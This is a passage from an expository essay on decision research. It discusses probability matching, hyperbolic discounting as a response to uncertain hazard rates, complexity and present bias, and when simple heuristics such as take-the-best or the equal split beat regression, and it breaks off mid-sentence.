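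The students' stated beliefs are more informative. In the second experiment, over 95 percent of the matchers agreed that the likelier colour was the better bet on any single roll, and over 70 percent agreed that each roll was unrelated to earlier ones, so most were not hoping to find a pattern. They also tended to agree that they should predict red on two-thirds of the rolls because two-thirds would come up red, the confusion that Koehler and James describe.

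Matching is easier to justify in the card task. The deck held seven cards marked "a" and three marked "b", so a student who always said "a" was certain to get exactly seven right. A student who named seven "a"s and three "b"s would average only 5.8 but would get more than seven right in 18 percent of shuffles. Someone who would enjoy a high score more than she would mind a low one could sensibly match. There is no such trade-off with the dice, because each roll is independent.

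### Practice, exploration and recent results

Many people stop matching if they have enough practice and a reason to improve. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, gave players large financial incentives, regular feedback and long training, and found that all three increased maximizing, which means always predicting the likelier outcome. After every 50 trials, players saw how well they had done and how well the best strategy would have done. In an experiment with 300 trials, 6 of 16 players predicted the likelier outcome at least 50 times in a row, as did 8 of 12 in an experiment with 1,800 trials.

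Shanks and his colleagues consider these results support for rational choice theory. Koehler and James are struck by how long people took to find such a simple strategy, even with repeated hints that they could do better. Both readings are fair. The results count against the idea that people are incapable of maximizing, but a third of the players in the longer experiment never settled on it, so experience leads people to maximize only slowly and unreliably.

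*Exploration and recency* offers an explanation for the slow progress. In the study, 84 young adults played a game in which one option paid off 70 percent of the time. The analysis used a reinforcement learning model, in which players adjust their estimate of each option after seeing its results. The study attributes poor performance mainly to exploration (trying an option that currently looks worse in order to learn about it) and recency (giving recent results more weight than old ones).

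Both habits are useful in many situations. Exploring helps when a person sees only the results of the options she tries, and relying on recent results helps when the odds may change. In the standard game, the player sees after each flash what either prediction would have earned, and the odds stay fixed, so neither habit helps her. But she may not know that the odds are fixed, and earlier researchers found that people did better when the experimenter frequently told them that they could not predict every outcome.

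On this view, a player can choose green 70 percent of the time without trying to match anything. A group average of 70 percent is even weaker evidence of matching. If 40 percent of players always predict green and the rest guess at random, the average is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70 percent, although nobody matches. This objection doesn't apply to the marble experiment, where Koehler and James counted individuals. Exploration and recency can't explain their results either, because the students received no feedback on their predictions.

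### When matching is reasonable

Matching is easiest to defend as rational when rivals share the rewards or when an option improves while nobody uses it. The usual norm of always picking the option that looks best is wrong in these cases, because dividing one's choices can earn more. Some of the pattern searchers in Gaissmaier and Schooler's experiments also have a good defence, because they didn't know how the outcomes arose and their interest in the sequence helped them when a pattern appeared. They could have looked for a pattern while always predicting the likelier outcome, although people who settle on that strategy may lose interest in looking.

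The defence does not cover players who copy the last result, or most people who still match after learning that the odds are fixed and the trials independent. If they want to earn as much as possible, they are making a mistake, even if the habit behind it works well elsewhere. A preference learner cannot distinguish between these kinds of people if its only data is a 70:30 split in someone's choices.

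## Hyperbolic discounting when rewards are uncertain

Someone who chooses between $50 today and $100 in six months often can't know the odds of receiving the later sum, because it depends on a promise. The usual pattern in such choices is called hyperbolic discounting, and many economists and psychologists have read it as a failure of self-control. People may instead be sensibly allowing for the chance that a delayed reward will never arrive. This explains much of what experimenters have measured, but not why people who plan to wait for a larger reward switch to a smaller one when it is near, which is the behavior that first made the pattern look irrational.

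### Why exponential discounting became the norm

Discounting a reward means valuing it less because it comes later. Exponential discounting reduces its value by the same proportion for each additional unit of delay. At 10 percent a year, $100 is worth $90 if it is one year away and $81 if it is two.

One argument for this rule is that a promised reward may be lost before it arrives. The hazard rate is the chance of that loss per unit of time. If it is a constant λ, the chance that the reward survives to time *t* is e^(−λt). *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) explains that this survival curve is also a discount curve, since a reward with a 60 percent chance of arriving is worth about 60 percent as much as a guaranteed one.

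The other argument is that exponential discounting keeps choices consistent over time. An exponential discounter's choice between two dated rewards depends on their sizes and the gap between them, not on how far off they both are. If she prefers $200 in three years to $100 in two, she will still prefer the $200 when the $100 falls due. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1956 that no other way of discounting by delay has this property, so anyone who uses one will make plans that she later wants to change. *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models* summarises his result.

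Experiments soon found people who seemed to do this. Rubinstein (2003), in *“Economics and Psychology”?*, describes a typical result from George Ainslie and Nick Haslam. Most people preferred a $100 cheque they could cash at once to a $200 cheque they could cash in two years, but they did not prefer $100 in six years to $200 in eight. Richard Thaler asked people how much they would need to be paid to wait for a lottery prize, and found that the average discount rate fell as the delay grew.

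Hyperbolic discounting fits these answers better. Its discount rate is high over short delays and lower over long ones, as in the formula 1/(1 + *k*t). With *k* = 0.2 a month, a reward loses 17 percent of its value over the first month of delay but only 6 percent between the twelfth month and the thirteenth. Many economists use a simpler version, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which discounts exponentially but also multiplies the value of every delayed reward by a constant β below 1.

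From such answers, researchers inferred that people's preferences reverse over time, so that they plan to take the larger, later reward and then switch to the smaller one as it draws near. The participants had answered both questions on the same day, so researchers had not seen anyone switch. The inference seems natural because in six years the choice between six and eight years will become a choice between now and two years. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, remarked that every experiment he knew of had taken place at a single point in time, and that researchers expected people to reverse their choices if asked again later.

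### Averaging over unknown hazard rates

Peter Sozou pointed out in 1998 that the argument from risk assumes people know the hazard rate, and usually they don't. Suppose that a promise has a constant hazard rate λ, and that a woman's uncertainty about it follows an exponential distribution with mean *k*:

f(λ) = (1/k) e^(−λ/k)

She thinks low hazard rates are the most likely, and higher ones progressively less so. To find the chance that the reward survives to time *t*, she averages the survival curves for all possible hazard rates, weighting each by its probability:

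S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ

Both integrals run from zero to infinity. The integral of e^(−aλ) over that range is 1/a, so

S(t) = (1/k) ÷ (t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt).

Each of the curves she averages is exponential, but the average is exactly hyperbolic.

Suppose that 50 of 100 promises are perfectly safe, and the other 50 come from people so unreliable that half of their remaining promises fail every month. After one month 75 promises are left, after two months 62.5, and after three months 56.25. The monthly loss falls from 25 percent to 17 and then to 10, although no individual promise has become safer. It falls because the unreliable promises fail early, so the ones left are mostly safe.

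The exact formula 1/(1 + kt) depends on the hazard rate having an exponential distribution. With other distributions the average only approximates a hyperbola, as *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* notes. But any uncertainty about a constant hazard rate makes the discount rate decline with delay. The researchers' norm is wrong in this situation, because a person who discounted at one fixed rate would ignore her uncertainty about the hazard rate.

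Unknown hazard rates don't explain all the data. People also discount large sums less steeply than small ones, and there is no obvious reason why a promise of $1,000 should be safer than a promise of $10, since the larger promise is, if anything, more tempting to break.

### Sixty dollars now or a hundred in six months

An example with *k* = 0.2 a month shows a limit of Sozou's result. A stranger offers a woman $60 now or $100 in six months. The later reward is worth 100/(1 + 0.2 × 6), or about $45, to her now, so she takes the $60.

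Now suppose he offers her $60 in twelve months or $100 in eighteen. The first is worth 60/3.4, or $17.60, and the second 100/4.6, or $21.70, so she plans to wait for the $100. Experimenters call this choice inconsistent with her earlier one, but both are correct.

Twelve months later, the $60 is due and she may choose again. The promise has lasted a year, which would be unlikely if the hazard rate were high, so she lowers her estimate of the rate. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies her original distribution by e^(−12λ), the chance of lasting twelve months at hazard rate λ. The result is another exponential distribution, in which 1/*k* has risen from 5 to 17, so *k* has fallen to 0.059. The $100 is now worth 100/(1 + 0.059 × 6), or $73.90, so she still waits.

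| When she chooses | Value of the $60 | Value of the $100 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New offer, $60 available now | $60.00 | $45.50 | $60 |
| Twelve months before the $60 is due | $17.60 | $21.70 | $100 |
| Twelve months later, having updated | $60.00 | $73.90 | $100 |
| Twelve months later, still using *k* = 0.2 | $60.00 | $45.50 | $60 |

She can't rationally switch, because a default during the first twelve months would wipe out both rewards. At the start, she therefore discounts both by the same factor for that risk. Once the year passes without a default, she removes that factor from both, and their order doesn't change.

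Only the last row is a preference reversal over time, and it requires her to forget everything she learned during the year. This mistake could cost her money. At the start, if she held the promise of $60, she would pay up to $4.10 to exchange it for the promise of $100. A year later, she would sell the $100 promise for as little as $45.50 in cash. A trader could therefore take her $60 promise and $4 in exchange for the $100 promise, then buy it back a year later for $46. She would end up with $42 instead of the $60 she could have kept.

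A declining discount rate is therefore different from a preference reversal. A declining rate describes how a person values rewards at various delays on one day, while a reversal means she doesn't stick to her plan. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, complain that writers use "hyperbolic discounting" for both. They add that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of a familiar lapse. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on their taxes on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but on April 1 they put it off. Someone who reasoned as Sozou describes would have noticed by late March that the chore had not gone away, so she would discount the eight hours on April 15 less than before and be more determined to do her taxes on April 1.

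Even an apparent switch can be sensible if the offers come from different people. After a year, a new stranger's promise is as doubtful as the first man's was at the start. The woman should therefore take the new stranger's $60 while still waiting for the $100 from the first man, who has kept his word. An observer or preference learner that recorded only amounts and dates could mistake this for a reversal.

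### How general the limit is

Omar Azfar's 1999 version of the argument, which Halevy summarises, adds ordinary exponential impatience to the unknown hazard rate. The apparent discount rate still declines with delay, and choices remain consistent.

Halevy separates a person's dislike of waiting from the hazard rate, which is the chance at each moment that a reward still available will be lost. He lets the hazard rate change over time in any way, and proves that a person who updates by Bayes' rule keeps to her plans if and only if she discounts exponentially for waiting itself. If she does, her measured discount rate declines exactly when the hazard rate does. Measured discount rates alone therefore can't show that someone has a self-control problem.

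He also applies the argument to death, which is harder because adults' risk of dying rises with age. He suggests that people don't know how frail they are, so each year they survive is a sign that they are robust. In the simplest version, this outweighs ageing only if a person's initial expected death rate is higher than the rate at which ageing raises it. Adult death rates roughly double every eight years, or rise by nearly 9 percent a year, so the person would have to start by expecting a yearly risk of death of nearly 9 percent. That is far too high for a healthy young adult, so the argument works much better for broken promises than for death.

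Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, rules out most of the remaining ways that uncertainty about rewards could explain preference reversals. He assumes that a reward available today is certain and that the chance of receiving a promised one falls steadily towards zero the later it is due. Under these assumptions, if a person weighs outcomes by their probabilities, as expected utility theory requires, her preference between two dated rewards never reverses as the dates approach, whatever the hazard rates.

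Saito's theorem allows reversals in people who violate expected utility theory. Many people show a "certainty effect", giving a sure thing more weight than its probability warrants. If only the present is certain, such a person will be drawn to a reward when it becomes available immediately. In *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time*, Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2020) work out the exact correspondence between the certainty effect and present bias, the special pull of immediate rewards.

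A 1995 experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma supports this connection. When both payments were certain, 82 percent of participants chose 100 guilders immediately over 110 in four weeks, but only 37 percent chose the 100 when both payments were 26 weeks further off. When each payment had only a 50 percent chance of being made, the figures were 39 and 33 percent, so uncertainty removed most of the effect of immediacy. The certainty effect explains present bias well but does little to show that it is rational, because the certainty effect is also labelled a bias and violates the usual norm for choices under risk.

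### Whether people treat delay as risk

These theories matter because people consider risk when they think about delay. Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, asked participants how likely they thought they were to receive rewards after various delays, and their estimates fell hyperbolically as the delay grew. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because participants gave the estimates after choosing between rewards, and the experimenters told them to keep their earlier answers in mind.

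Luhmann and Bixter (2014) made that criticism in *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize “Irrational” Temporal Preferences* and tried a less obvious question. They asked 42 students how likely everyday opportunities, such as an open place on a college course, were to stay open for a further period, given how long they had already been open. The average answer was 44 percent when students had no information about an opportunity's past, 48 percent when it had been open for a short time, 50 percent for a medium time and 53 percent for a long time.

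The students were thus reasoning roughly as Sozou's argument requires, though the differences are small. Luhmann and Bixter conclude that such beliefs make seemingly irrational shifts in patience reasonable. That is right for two answers given on the same day, but their finding has the opposite implication for a change of mind over time, because people who trust an offer more the longer it lasts should become more willing to wait for it.

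Trust also affects how long people wait. Halevy cites a 1956 experiment by Alvin Mahrer in which children chose delayed rewards more often after the experimenter had strengthened their trust in the person making the promise. In a 2013 study, Celeste Kidd and colleagues offered young children one marshmallow now or two if they waited. Beforehand, an adult had promised each child better art supplies, then either brought them or returned without them and apologized. Children waited about twelve minutes on average if the adult had brought the supplies, and about three if she hadn't. Giving in quickly was reasonable when the adult had just broken her promises.

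Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable added that giving up partway through a wait can be reasonable if its length is unknown. Suppose that half of all waits last 5 minutes and half last 60. At the start, the average wait is 32.5 minutes. A child who has waited just over 5 minutes knows that almost 55 remain. If two marshmallows are worth a wait of 40 minutes but not 55, she should start waiting and then stop. Both choices are reasonable given what she knows at the time, whereas the unknown hazard rate could not justify her change of mind.

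### Rewards that may come early

Dasgupta and Maskin base a fuller theory on uncertain timing. Their example is a blackbird that can watch only one of two bushes, a raspberry or a blackberry. The raspberries will probably ripen first, but the blackberries are more nourishing. Either might ripen early, and crows might strip a bush before the blackbird gets anything.

Let *V* be the food value of a bush, *T* the day it is due to ripen, *r* the hazard rate for crows, and *q* the chance per day of early ripening, as judged on day 0. If a bush has neither ripened nor been stripped by day *t*, its value to the bird is

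V × [(q̂/r)(1 − e^(−r(T − t))) + (1 − q̂(T − t)) e^(−r(T − t))],

where q̂ = q/(1 − qt) is the updated chance per day of early ripening. The first term in the large brackets covers early ripening and the second covers ripening on the due date.

Suppose that the raspberries are worth 10 units and due on day 10, the blackberries are worth 15 and due on day 20, *r* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.04. These are the values while neither bush has ripened:

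| Day | Raspberries | Blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 |

The bird should start at the blackberry bush and move to the raspberries between days 5 and 6. At first, the blackberries appeal mostly because they have an 80 percent chance of ripening early. That chance shrinks as days pass with no ripe fruit. The raspberries' chance of ripening early shrinks too, but this matters less because they are due soon anyway. The switch is a true preference reversal and also the best policy. It does not contradict Saito's theorem, because the reward's timing is uncertain as well as its survival.

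The result needs some assumptions about timing. If the raspberries could ripen in the first few days but the blackberries could not, a few days without ripe fruit would be bad news only about the raspberries, and the bird would have no reason to switch to them.

In a series of experiments, some pigeons learned to do something very like preventing themselves from switching to a smaller, earlier meal. A bird that switches for good reasons would not want to do this. In Dasgupta and Maskin's simplified account, a pigeon pecked one of two keys to choose a small meal soon or a large meal later, and could change its choice before the small meal arrived. Pecking a third key at the start removed the chance to change. Few pigeons used the third key often in early rounds, but a large fraction of those that had repeatedly switched from the large meal to the small one eventually began to use it and to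 wait for the large meal.

Dasgupta and Maskin explain this by supposing that pigeons evolved an urge that suits uncertain timing. In the laboratory the delays are fixed, so the urge misleads them, and with practice they learn to block it. On this view, following such an urge would also be a mistake for a person offered $60 or $100 on guaranteed dates. This is only one possible evolutionary explanation, since nobody has measured how often food ripened early in the environments where pigeons evolved.

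### Uncertain interest rates and imprecise foresight

Money now is also worth more than money later because one can invest it. If future interest rates are unknown, averaging over them has the same flattening effect as averaging over hazard rates. Suppose the rate will be either 1 percent or 7 percent forever, with equal probability. Averaging the two discount curves gives an effective rate of about 4 percent for a payment due in a year but only 1.7 percent for one due in a century. At 7 percent, a payment due in a century has almost no present value, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1 percent case.

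Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009), in *Hyperbolic Discounting is Rational*, study a more realistic case in which today's interest rate is known but later rates drift unpredictably. They show that hyperbolic discounting can then be rational and exponential discounting irrational. Said explains that the result holds for the distant future, when rates could have changed a lot, while over short periods discounting stays close to exponential. Hyperbolic discounting gives the far future much more weight, which matters for environmental policy. But the result does little to explain the experimental findings, because people's discount rates fall most sharply over the first few months, when interest rates are easiest to predict.

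A model by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson replaces uncertainty about the world with imprecise foresight. Even a perfectly patient person may find it hard to imagine how much she will enjoy a distant reward. If her forecasts are noisy, she should adjust them towards an average value. When the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay *t*, the proper weight on her forecast is 1/(1 + *ct*), where *c* is the noise variance added per unit of time divided by the variance of the rewards themselves. This is Sozou's formula with a different interpretation. Such a person might change her mind as a reward came near, because she could judge its value more accurately, but she would have no reason to restrict her choices in advance.

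### The same curve with no delay

All of these explanations assume that people react to something about the future. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested whether the pattern also appears when payment is immediate. They asked people to value delayed payments, such as $40 in six months, and immediate payments described in a roundabout way, such as $40 "shrunk" six times by 4 percent. The shrunken $40 is $31.31 paid today, with no delay or uncertainty, so any other valuation is an arithmetical error.

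Five hundred people did both tasks. They valued shrunken payments too low after a few steps and too high after many, which is the hyperbolic pattern. Measured as a yearly rate, their apparent impatience fell by 4.8 percentage points for each additional twelve steps and by 5.6 points for each additional year of real delay, so the decline was 86 percent as strong when no time was involved. People's answers in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.34.

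In another experiment, 645 people valued delayed payments and then stated how sure they were that their answers reflected what the money was worth to them. They also answered some questions twice. When people were completely sure and gave the same answer both times, their discounting was close to exponential. Their discount rate fell with longer delays by only a tenth as much as in the other answers. Another 302 people had 25 seconds to decide and had to work out either the amounts or the dates from sums, which made their answers more hyperbolic.

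Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, found that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. This would be odd if their impatience were a settled preference. Oprea had earlier studied choices between lotteries using similar versions without delay or risk.

Under the complexity explanation, hyperbolic discounting is still an error, but one of calculation rather than self-control. People who find it hard to combine an amount with a delay settle on values that vary too little with the length of the delay. They discount rewards a month away too much and rewards seven years away too little. The remedy would be help with the calculation.

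There is strong evidence that such errors occur, but less clarity about how much of ordinary discounting they explain. Two similar curves can have different causes, and with a correlation of 0.34, people's answers about shrunken payments account for only about 12 percent of the variation in their answers about delay. The questions about delayed money in this comparison were also hypothetical, though in a separate experiment with real food-delivery vouchers, the hyperbolic pattern was again associated with doubt and inconsistency.

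Complexity does not explain the choice between $60 and $100. The gap there is six months in both versions, so someone who is only insensitive to the length of a gap should answer both the same way. Enke and colleagues checked this by moving both payments four or six months further off. With real delays, people's yearly impatience fell by about 4 percentage points. With shrunken payments it rose by about 4 points, and people's doubts about their answers did not predict the effect of the shift. So a small present bias remains after allowing for complexity, though much less than the overall shape of the curve suggests. When Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the shrunken payments, which involved no waiting, they got a β of 0.85, a value that would normally indicate substantial present bias.

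Rubinstein had already argued that people were not applying any discount curve. He asked some students to choose between $467.00 in June 2004 and $607.07 a year later, and 55 percent were willing to wait. He asked others to choose between $467.00 on June 16, 2005, and $467.39 the next day, and only 46 percent were willing to wait. A hyperbolic discounter discounts nearer days more steeply, so if she won't wait one day for 39 cents in June 2005, she should want at least 39 cents a day, or $142.35 in total, to wait through the year before. The first offer paid only $140.07 extra, so more people should have waited in the second question.

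The difference between the two percentages could just barely be due to chance. But in another experiment, about a quarter of the people who answered both questions contradicted themselves in a similar way. They refused a $2 discount for a one-day delay in receiving a stereo two months from now, but accepted a $120 discount for a 60-day delay starting tomorrow. Rubinstein thinks people look for an easy comparison. If two prices seem similar, they ignore them and decide by the dates.

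### When people really change their minds

To test whether people reverse their preferences, researchers have to ask the same people about the same rewards at least twice. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen did this with snacks in 1998. Office workers chose a snack for the following week and could choose again when the time came. Many who had planned to eat something healthy switched to something less healthy. Doubt about whether the snack would arrive can hardly explain the switch, since both kinds were available immediately at the second choice.

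In 2015, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger reported a longer study using tedious computer work. Participants divided tasks between two dates, first in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. The second time, they assigned about 9 percent less work to the earlier date than they had planned. The same people showed very little present bias in choices about money. Money is a poor measure of impatience because people can borrow it, save it and choose when to spend it.

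People can have good reasons to change their plans. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Arijit Mukherji pointed out that people know how they feel today but not how they will feel on some future day. Someone who would have planned to wait for $100 may need $60 now because her car has just broken down. But such news can make a person either more or less patient, so it is a less convincing explanation when most changes go in the same direction, as they did with the snacks and the work.

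Wanting to commit to a choice is better evidence of a self-control problem than switching is. A person who expects to switch only for good reasons should want to keep her options open, while one who expects to give in to temptation may want to remove the tempting option. Strotz described people who put money into Christmas savings accounts because they could not withdraw it early. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch found in 2002 that many students chose binding early deadlines for their coursework, although the only benefit was pressure to start.

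Halevy reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Mukherji found little demand for commitment in their own experiment. In the study of tedious work, 59 percent of participants chose to make their earlier plan more binding when this was free, but very few would pay even a small amount for it. Low demand doesn't prove that people are consistent, because someone who doesn't foresee her own lapses has no reason to guard against them.

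Outside the laboratory, Blow, Browning and Crawford (2021) worked out what quasi-hyperbolic discounting implies for household spending and compared this with survey records that follow the same households over time. The quasi-hyperbolic model fitted the records better than the alternatives they considered, including exponential discounting. Spending records can't show what a household had planned, but unlike answers given on a single day, they include decisions that people made repeatedly over time.

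## When simple heuristics beat fuller calculation

Sozou defends people by pointing out that their critics overlooked the risk that a promise will fail. With heuristics, the usual complaint is instead that people ignore useful information they have. Psychologists have mostly treated this as carelessness or, more kindly, as a way to save effort by giving up some accuracy.

Ecological rationality judges a strategy by how well it fits its environment, so it counts ignoring information as an error only if using that information would give better results there. In *As-If Behavioral Economics*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) propose this standard as a replacement for the usual one, consistency with a set of axioms. The idea owes much to Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, who compared the mind and its environment to the blades of a pair of scissors.

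People sometimes get more accurate answers by using less information, even when they could use the rest without extra effort. For example, companies often have to guess which past customers will buy again. Managers at one airline counted a customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase, and ignored how much and how often the customer had bought before. Two business professors, Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim, compared this rule with a statistical model that estimated purchase and dropout rates from past data. *Taking Heuristics Seriously* (Gigerenzer, 2016) reports that, to their surprise, the rule classified 77 percent of the airline's customers correctly and the model 74 percent. At a clothing retailer, the figures were 83 and 75 percent. At an online CD shop, where managers used a six-month limit, the two methods tied.

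### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a baker sells an average of 52 loaves on dry days and 48 on wet days, with a standard deviation of 10 for each. She doesn't know these figures, but she has sales records for four dry days and four wet ones. She could use the average of the dry-day records to forecast dry days and the average of the wet-day records to forecast wet days, or she could ignore the weather and use the average of all eight days for every forecast.

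The expected squared error of a forecast has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Suppose the baker makes the same forecast many times, each time from a new set of records. Bias is the average of these forecasts minus the true average. Variance measures how widely the forecasts scatter around their own average. Noise is the unpredictable day-to-day variation, which here is 10², or 100.

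The separate averages have no bias, but each comes from only four days, so its variance is 100/4, or 25. The single average is 2 loaves too low for dry days and 2 too high for wet ones, which gives a squared bias of 4. But it comes from eight days, so its variance is only 12.5. The table also shows what happens if she has ten times as many records:

| Forecast | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Error on new days | Error on recorded days |
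|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate averages, 8 records | 0 | 25 | 100 | 125 | 75 |
| Single average, 8 records | 4 | 12.5 | 100 | 116.5 | 91.5 |
| Separate averages, 80 records | 0 | 2.5 | 100 | 102.5 | 97.5 |
| Single average, 80 records | 4 | 1.25 | 100 | 105.25 | 102.75 |

With eight records, the separate averages fit the recorded days better but predict new days worse. Statisticians call this overfitting. The forecasts reflect chance variation in the sample as well as the real effect of the weather. The baker predicts sales better by ignoring the weather until she has records for 13 days of each kind, even though the weather affects her sales all along.

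In a similar example from *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Brighton generated noisy temperature readings from a cubic curve and fitted other curves to samples of 30 readings. A quadratic curve cannot match a cubic one exactly, so its forecasts are biased. It still predicted temperatures better than a far more flexible tenth-degree curve, which had no bias but changed too much from sample to sample.

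The airline's nine-month rule has some bias but no variance if the managers fix the limit in advance. They presumably chose nine months after years of experience with customers, though, so the rule may reflect more information than it seems to.

### Take-the-best

In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) proposed a family of heuristics for making decisions based on one good reason. The best known is take-the-best, which people can use to judge, for instance, which of two German cities has more inhabitants. It relies on cues, or yes-or-no facts, such as whether a city is a state capital or has a football team in the top league.

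A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among pairs of cities that differ on it. Suppose that in 100 pairs, one city has a top team and the other doesn't. If the city with the team is larger in 80 of them, the validity is 80 percent. The heuristic has three rules:

1. Check the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue that one city has and the other lacks.
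3. Choose the city that has it.

Here are two cities with nine cues, listed from most to least valid:

| Cue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| City B | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

Both cities have cue 1, so it doesn't help. City A has cue 2 and City B lacks it, so the search ends and the answer is City A. Someone using tallying, the heuristic of counting all the cues, would choose City B, which has six to City A's five.

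The better answer depends on how much the cues differ in validity. Suppose the cues are independent, so their odds multiply. Cue 2 has a validity of 90 percent (odds of 9 to 1), and each later cue has a validity of 60 percent (odds of 1.5 to 1). Cues 3, 4 and 7 favour City B and cue 9 favours City A, so together these four favour City B by 1.5³/1.5, or 2.25 to 1. Including cue 2, the odds are 9/2.25, or 4 to 1, that City A is larger, so take-the-best gives the right answer. If cue 2 had a validity of only 65 percent, City B would have a 55 percent chance of being larger, and tallying would be right.

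In the original version, someone who had heard of only one of the cities chose that one without checking any cues. Recognition can be a good guide. Researchers asked amateur tennis players which Wimbledon competitors they had heard of, and Gigerenzer reports that their answers predicted winners at least as well as the official rankings did.

### Contests on new data

In the 1990s, Gigerenzer's group tested take-the-best against multiple regression, which gives each cue a weight fitted to the data. They expected the heuristic to be slightly less accurate. A 1999 contest covered 20 datasets on topics such as house prices, professors' salaries and how long mammals sleep. Each method learned from part of the data and then predicted the rest. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that regression fitted the known cases best, but that both take-the-best and tallying predicted new cases more accurately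 on average. Take-the-best was the most accurate, although it used only 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for regression and tallying. Experienced decision theorists whom the group asked to guess the result consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

The comparison put regression at a disadvantage because the researchers had converted measurements into yes-or-no cues by splitting them at the median. Regression could use only whether a house had above-median living space, not how much it had. The result therefore shows that fitted weights can make predictions worse, but not that a person with the exact measurements should ignore them.

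Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, gave take-the-best a harder test with 83 German cities and nine cues. They compared it with a neural network, a decision-tree program and two methods that judge a new pair of cities by its similarity to known pairs. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when up to about 40 percent of the pairs were available for learning, but fell slightly behind when more were available. The scores were so close that Chater and colleagues thought the task a poor way to tell the methods apart, and they saw no strong reason to prefer take-the-best as a model of how people think.

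However, their test cases included the pairs the programs had learned from, which rewards overfitting. When Brighton later tested the methods only on new pairs, take-the-best beat every rival at every sample size. He found similar results in most of the 20 datasets.

Whether a heuristic beats regression can still depend on the amount of data. Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), reanalysed the house-price data, which contain 231 pairs of houses and ten cues. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after training on 20 pairs, but worse after training on 100. More recent contests have included random forests, which combine many decision trees. Gigerenzer's group reports that simple heuristics did as well as random forests or better on some datasets, which is a weaker claim than doing better on average.

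### When one good reason is enough

Small samples and noisy data favour take-the-best because both increase the variance of more flexible methods. Take-the-best also does better when one cue matters much more than the rest. In the example of the two cities, cue 2 would have to outweigh the seven later cues combined to be decisive whatever their values. Their combined odds could reach 1.5⁷, or about 17 to 1, so cue 2 would need a validity of about 95 percent. If the cues are independent and each one outweighs all the later ones combined, no method can beat take-the-best.

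That proof assumes that the person already knows the right order of the cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested what happens when the order has to be learned from a sample. They compared take-the-best with a more thorough version, which ranks each remaining cue by its success on the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. Take-the-best did worse in an artificial environment with independent cues, each of which outweighed all the later ones, but better in one where every cue was as closely related to the right answer as possible. Neither method had much bias in either environment, so the difference came almost entirely from variance. Take-the-best is therefore not guaranteed to predict best after a small sample, even when a dominant cue makes it a good rule in principle.

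Correlated cues favour take-the-best for a different reason. A football team's league position and the number of goals it has scored give much the same information, so someone who checks only one of them loses little. Regression has to estimate a separate weight for each, which is hard to do from a few matches. Tallying also benefits from correlated cues. Early research found that it did well when the cues explained no more than half of the variation in the outcome and there were at most ten cases per cue.

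### Dividing money equally

The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for showing how to choose investments with the best balance of return and risk. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, he ignored his own method when he invested for retirement and divided his money equally among the options, a strategy known as the equal-split rule, or 1/N.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared the equal split with 14 optimizing models, including Markowitz's, on seven investment problems. Each month, the models chose investments using the previous ten years of stock data. Among the 15 strategies, the equal split ranked first for certainty-equivalent return, which is the guaranteed return an investor would accept instead of the risky one. It ranked second for how little trading it required, and fifth for the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above a safe rate divided by the standard deviation. None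 of the models consistently earned better returns than the equal split.

Ten years is a short time for comparing investments. Suppose that two unrelated funds have monthly returns with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that one earns 0.2 points a month more on average. After ten years, the worse fund will have the better record almost four times in ten. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take about 280 years of data.

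Differences in risk show up much sooner, and an investor who ignores them can lose a lot by splitting equally. If two unrelated funds have the same expected return but standard deviations of 10 and 30 percent, an equal split has a standard deviation of 15.8 percent. Putting 90 percent of the money in the safer fund would cut this to 9.5 percent without lowering the expected return. The result of an equal split also depends on which funds are offered. With five share funds and one bond fund, an investor would put 83 percent of her savings into shares, even if she retires next year. The equal split should therefore do well when there are many similar options and little reliable data, and badly when a few options differ in large, lasting ways.

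### Heuristics as extreme assumptions

Chater and colleagues point out that regression is not the rational standard in these comparisons. It assumes that the effects of different cues add up, which is true only in special cases, whereas the laws of probability are supposed to hold everywhere. A heuristic can therefore beat regression without casting doubt on probability theory.

Parpart and colleagues proved a closer connection between heuristics and probability theory. In Bayesian inference, a person combines new data with a prior, which represents what she believed beforehand. Ordinary regression has in effect no prior, so it takes small samples at face value. A variant known as ridge regression chooses the weights that minimize

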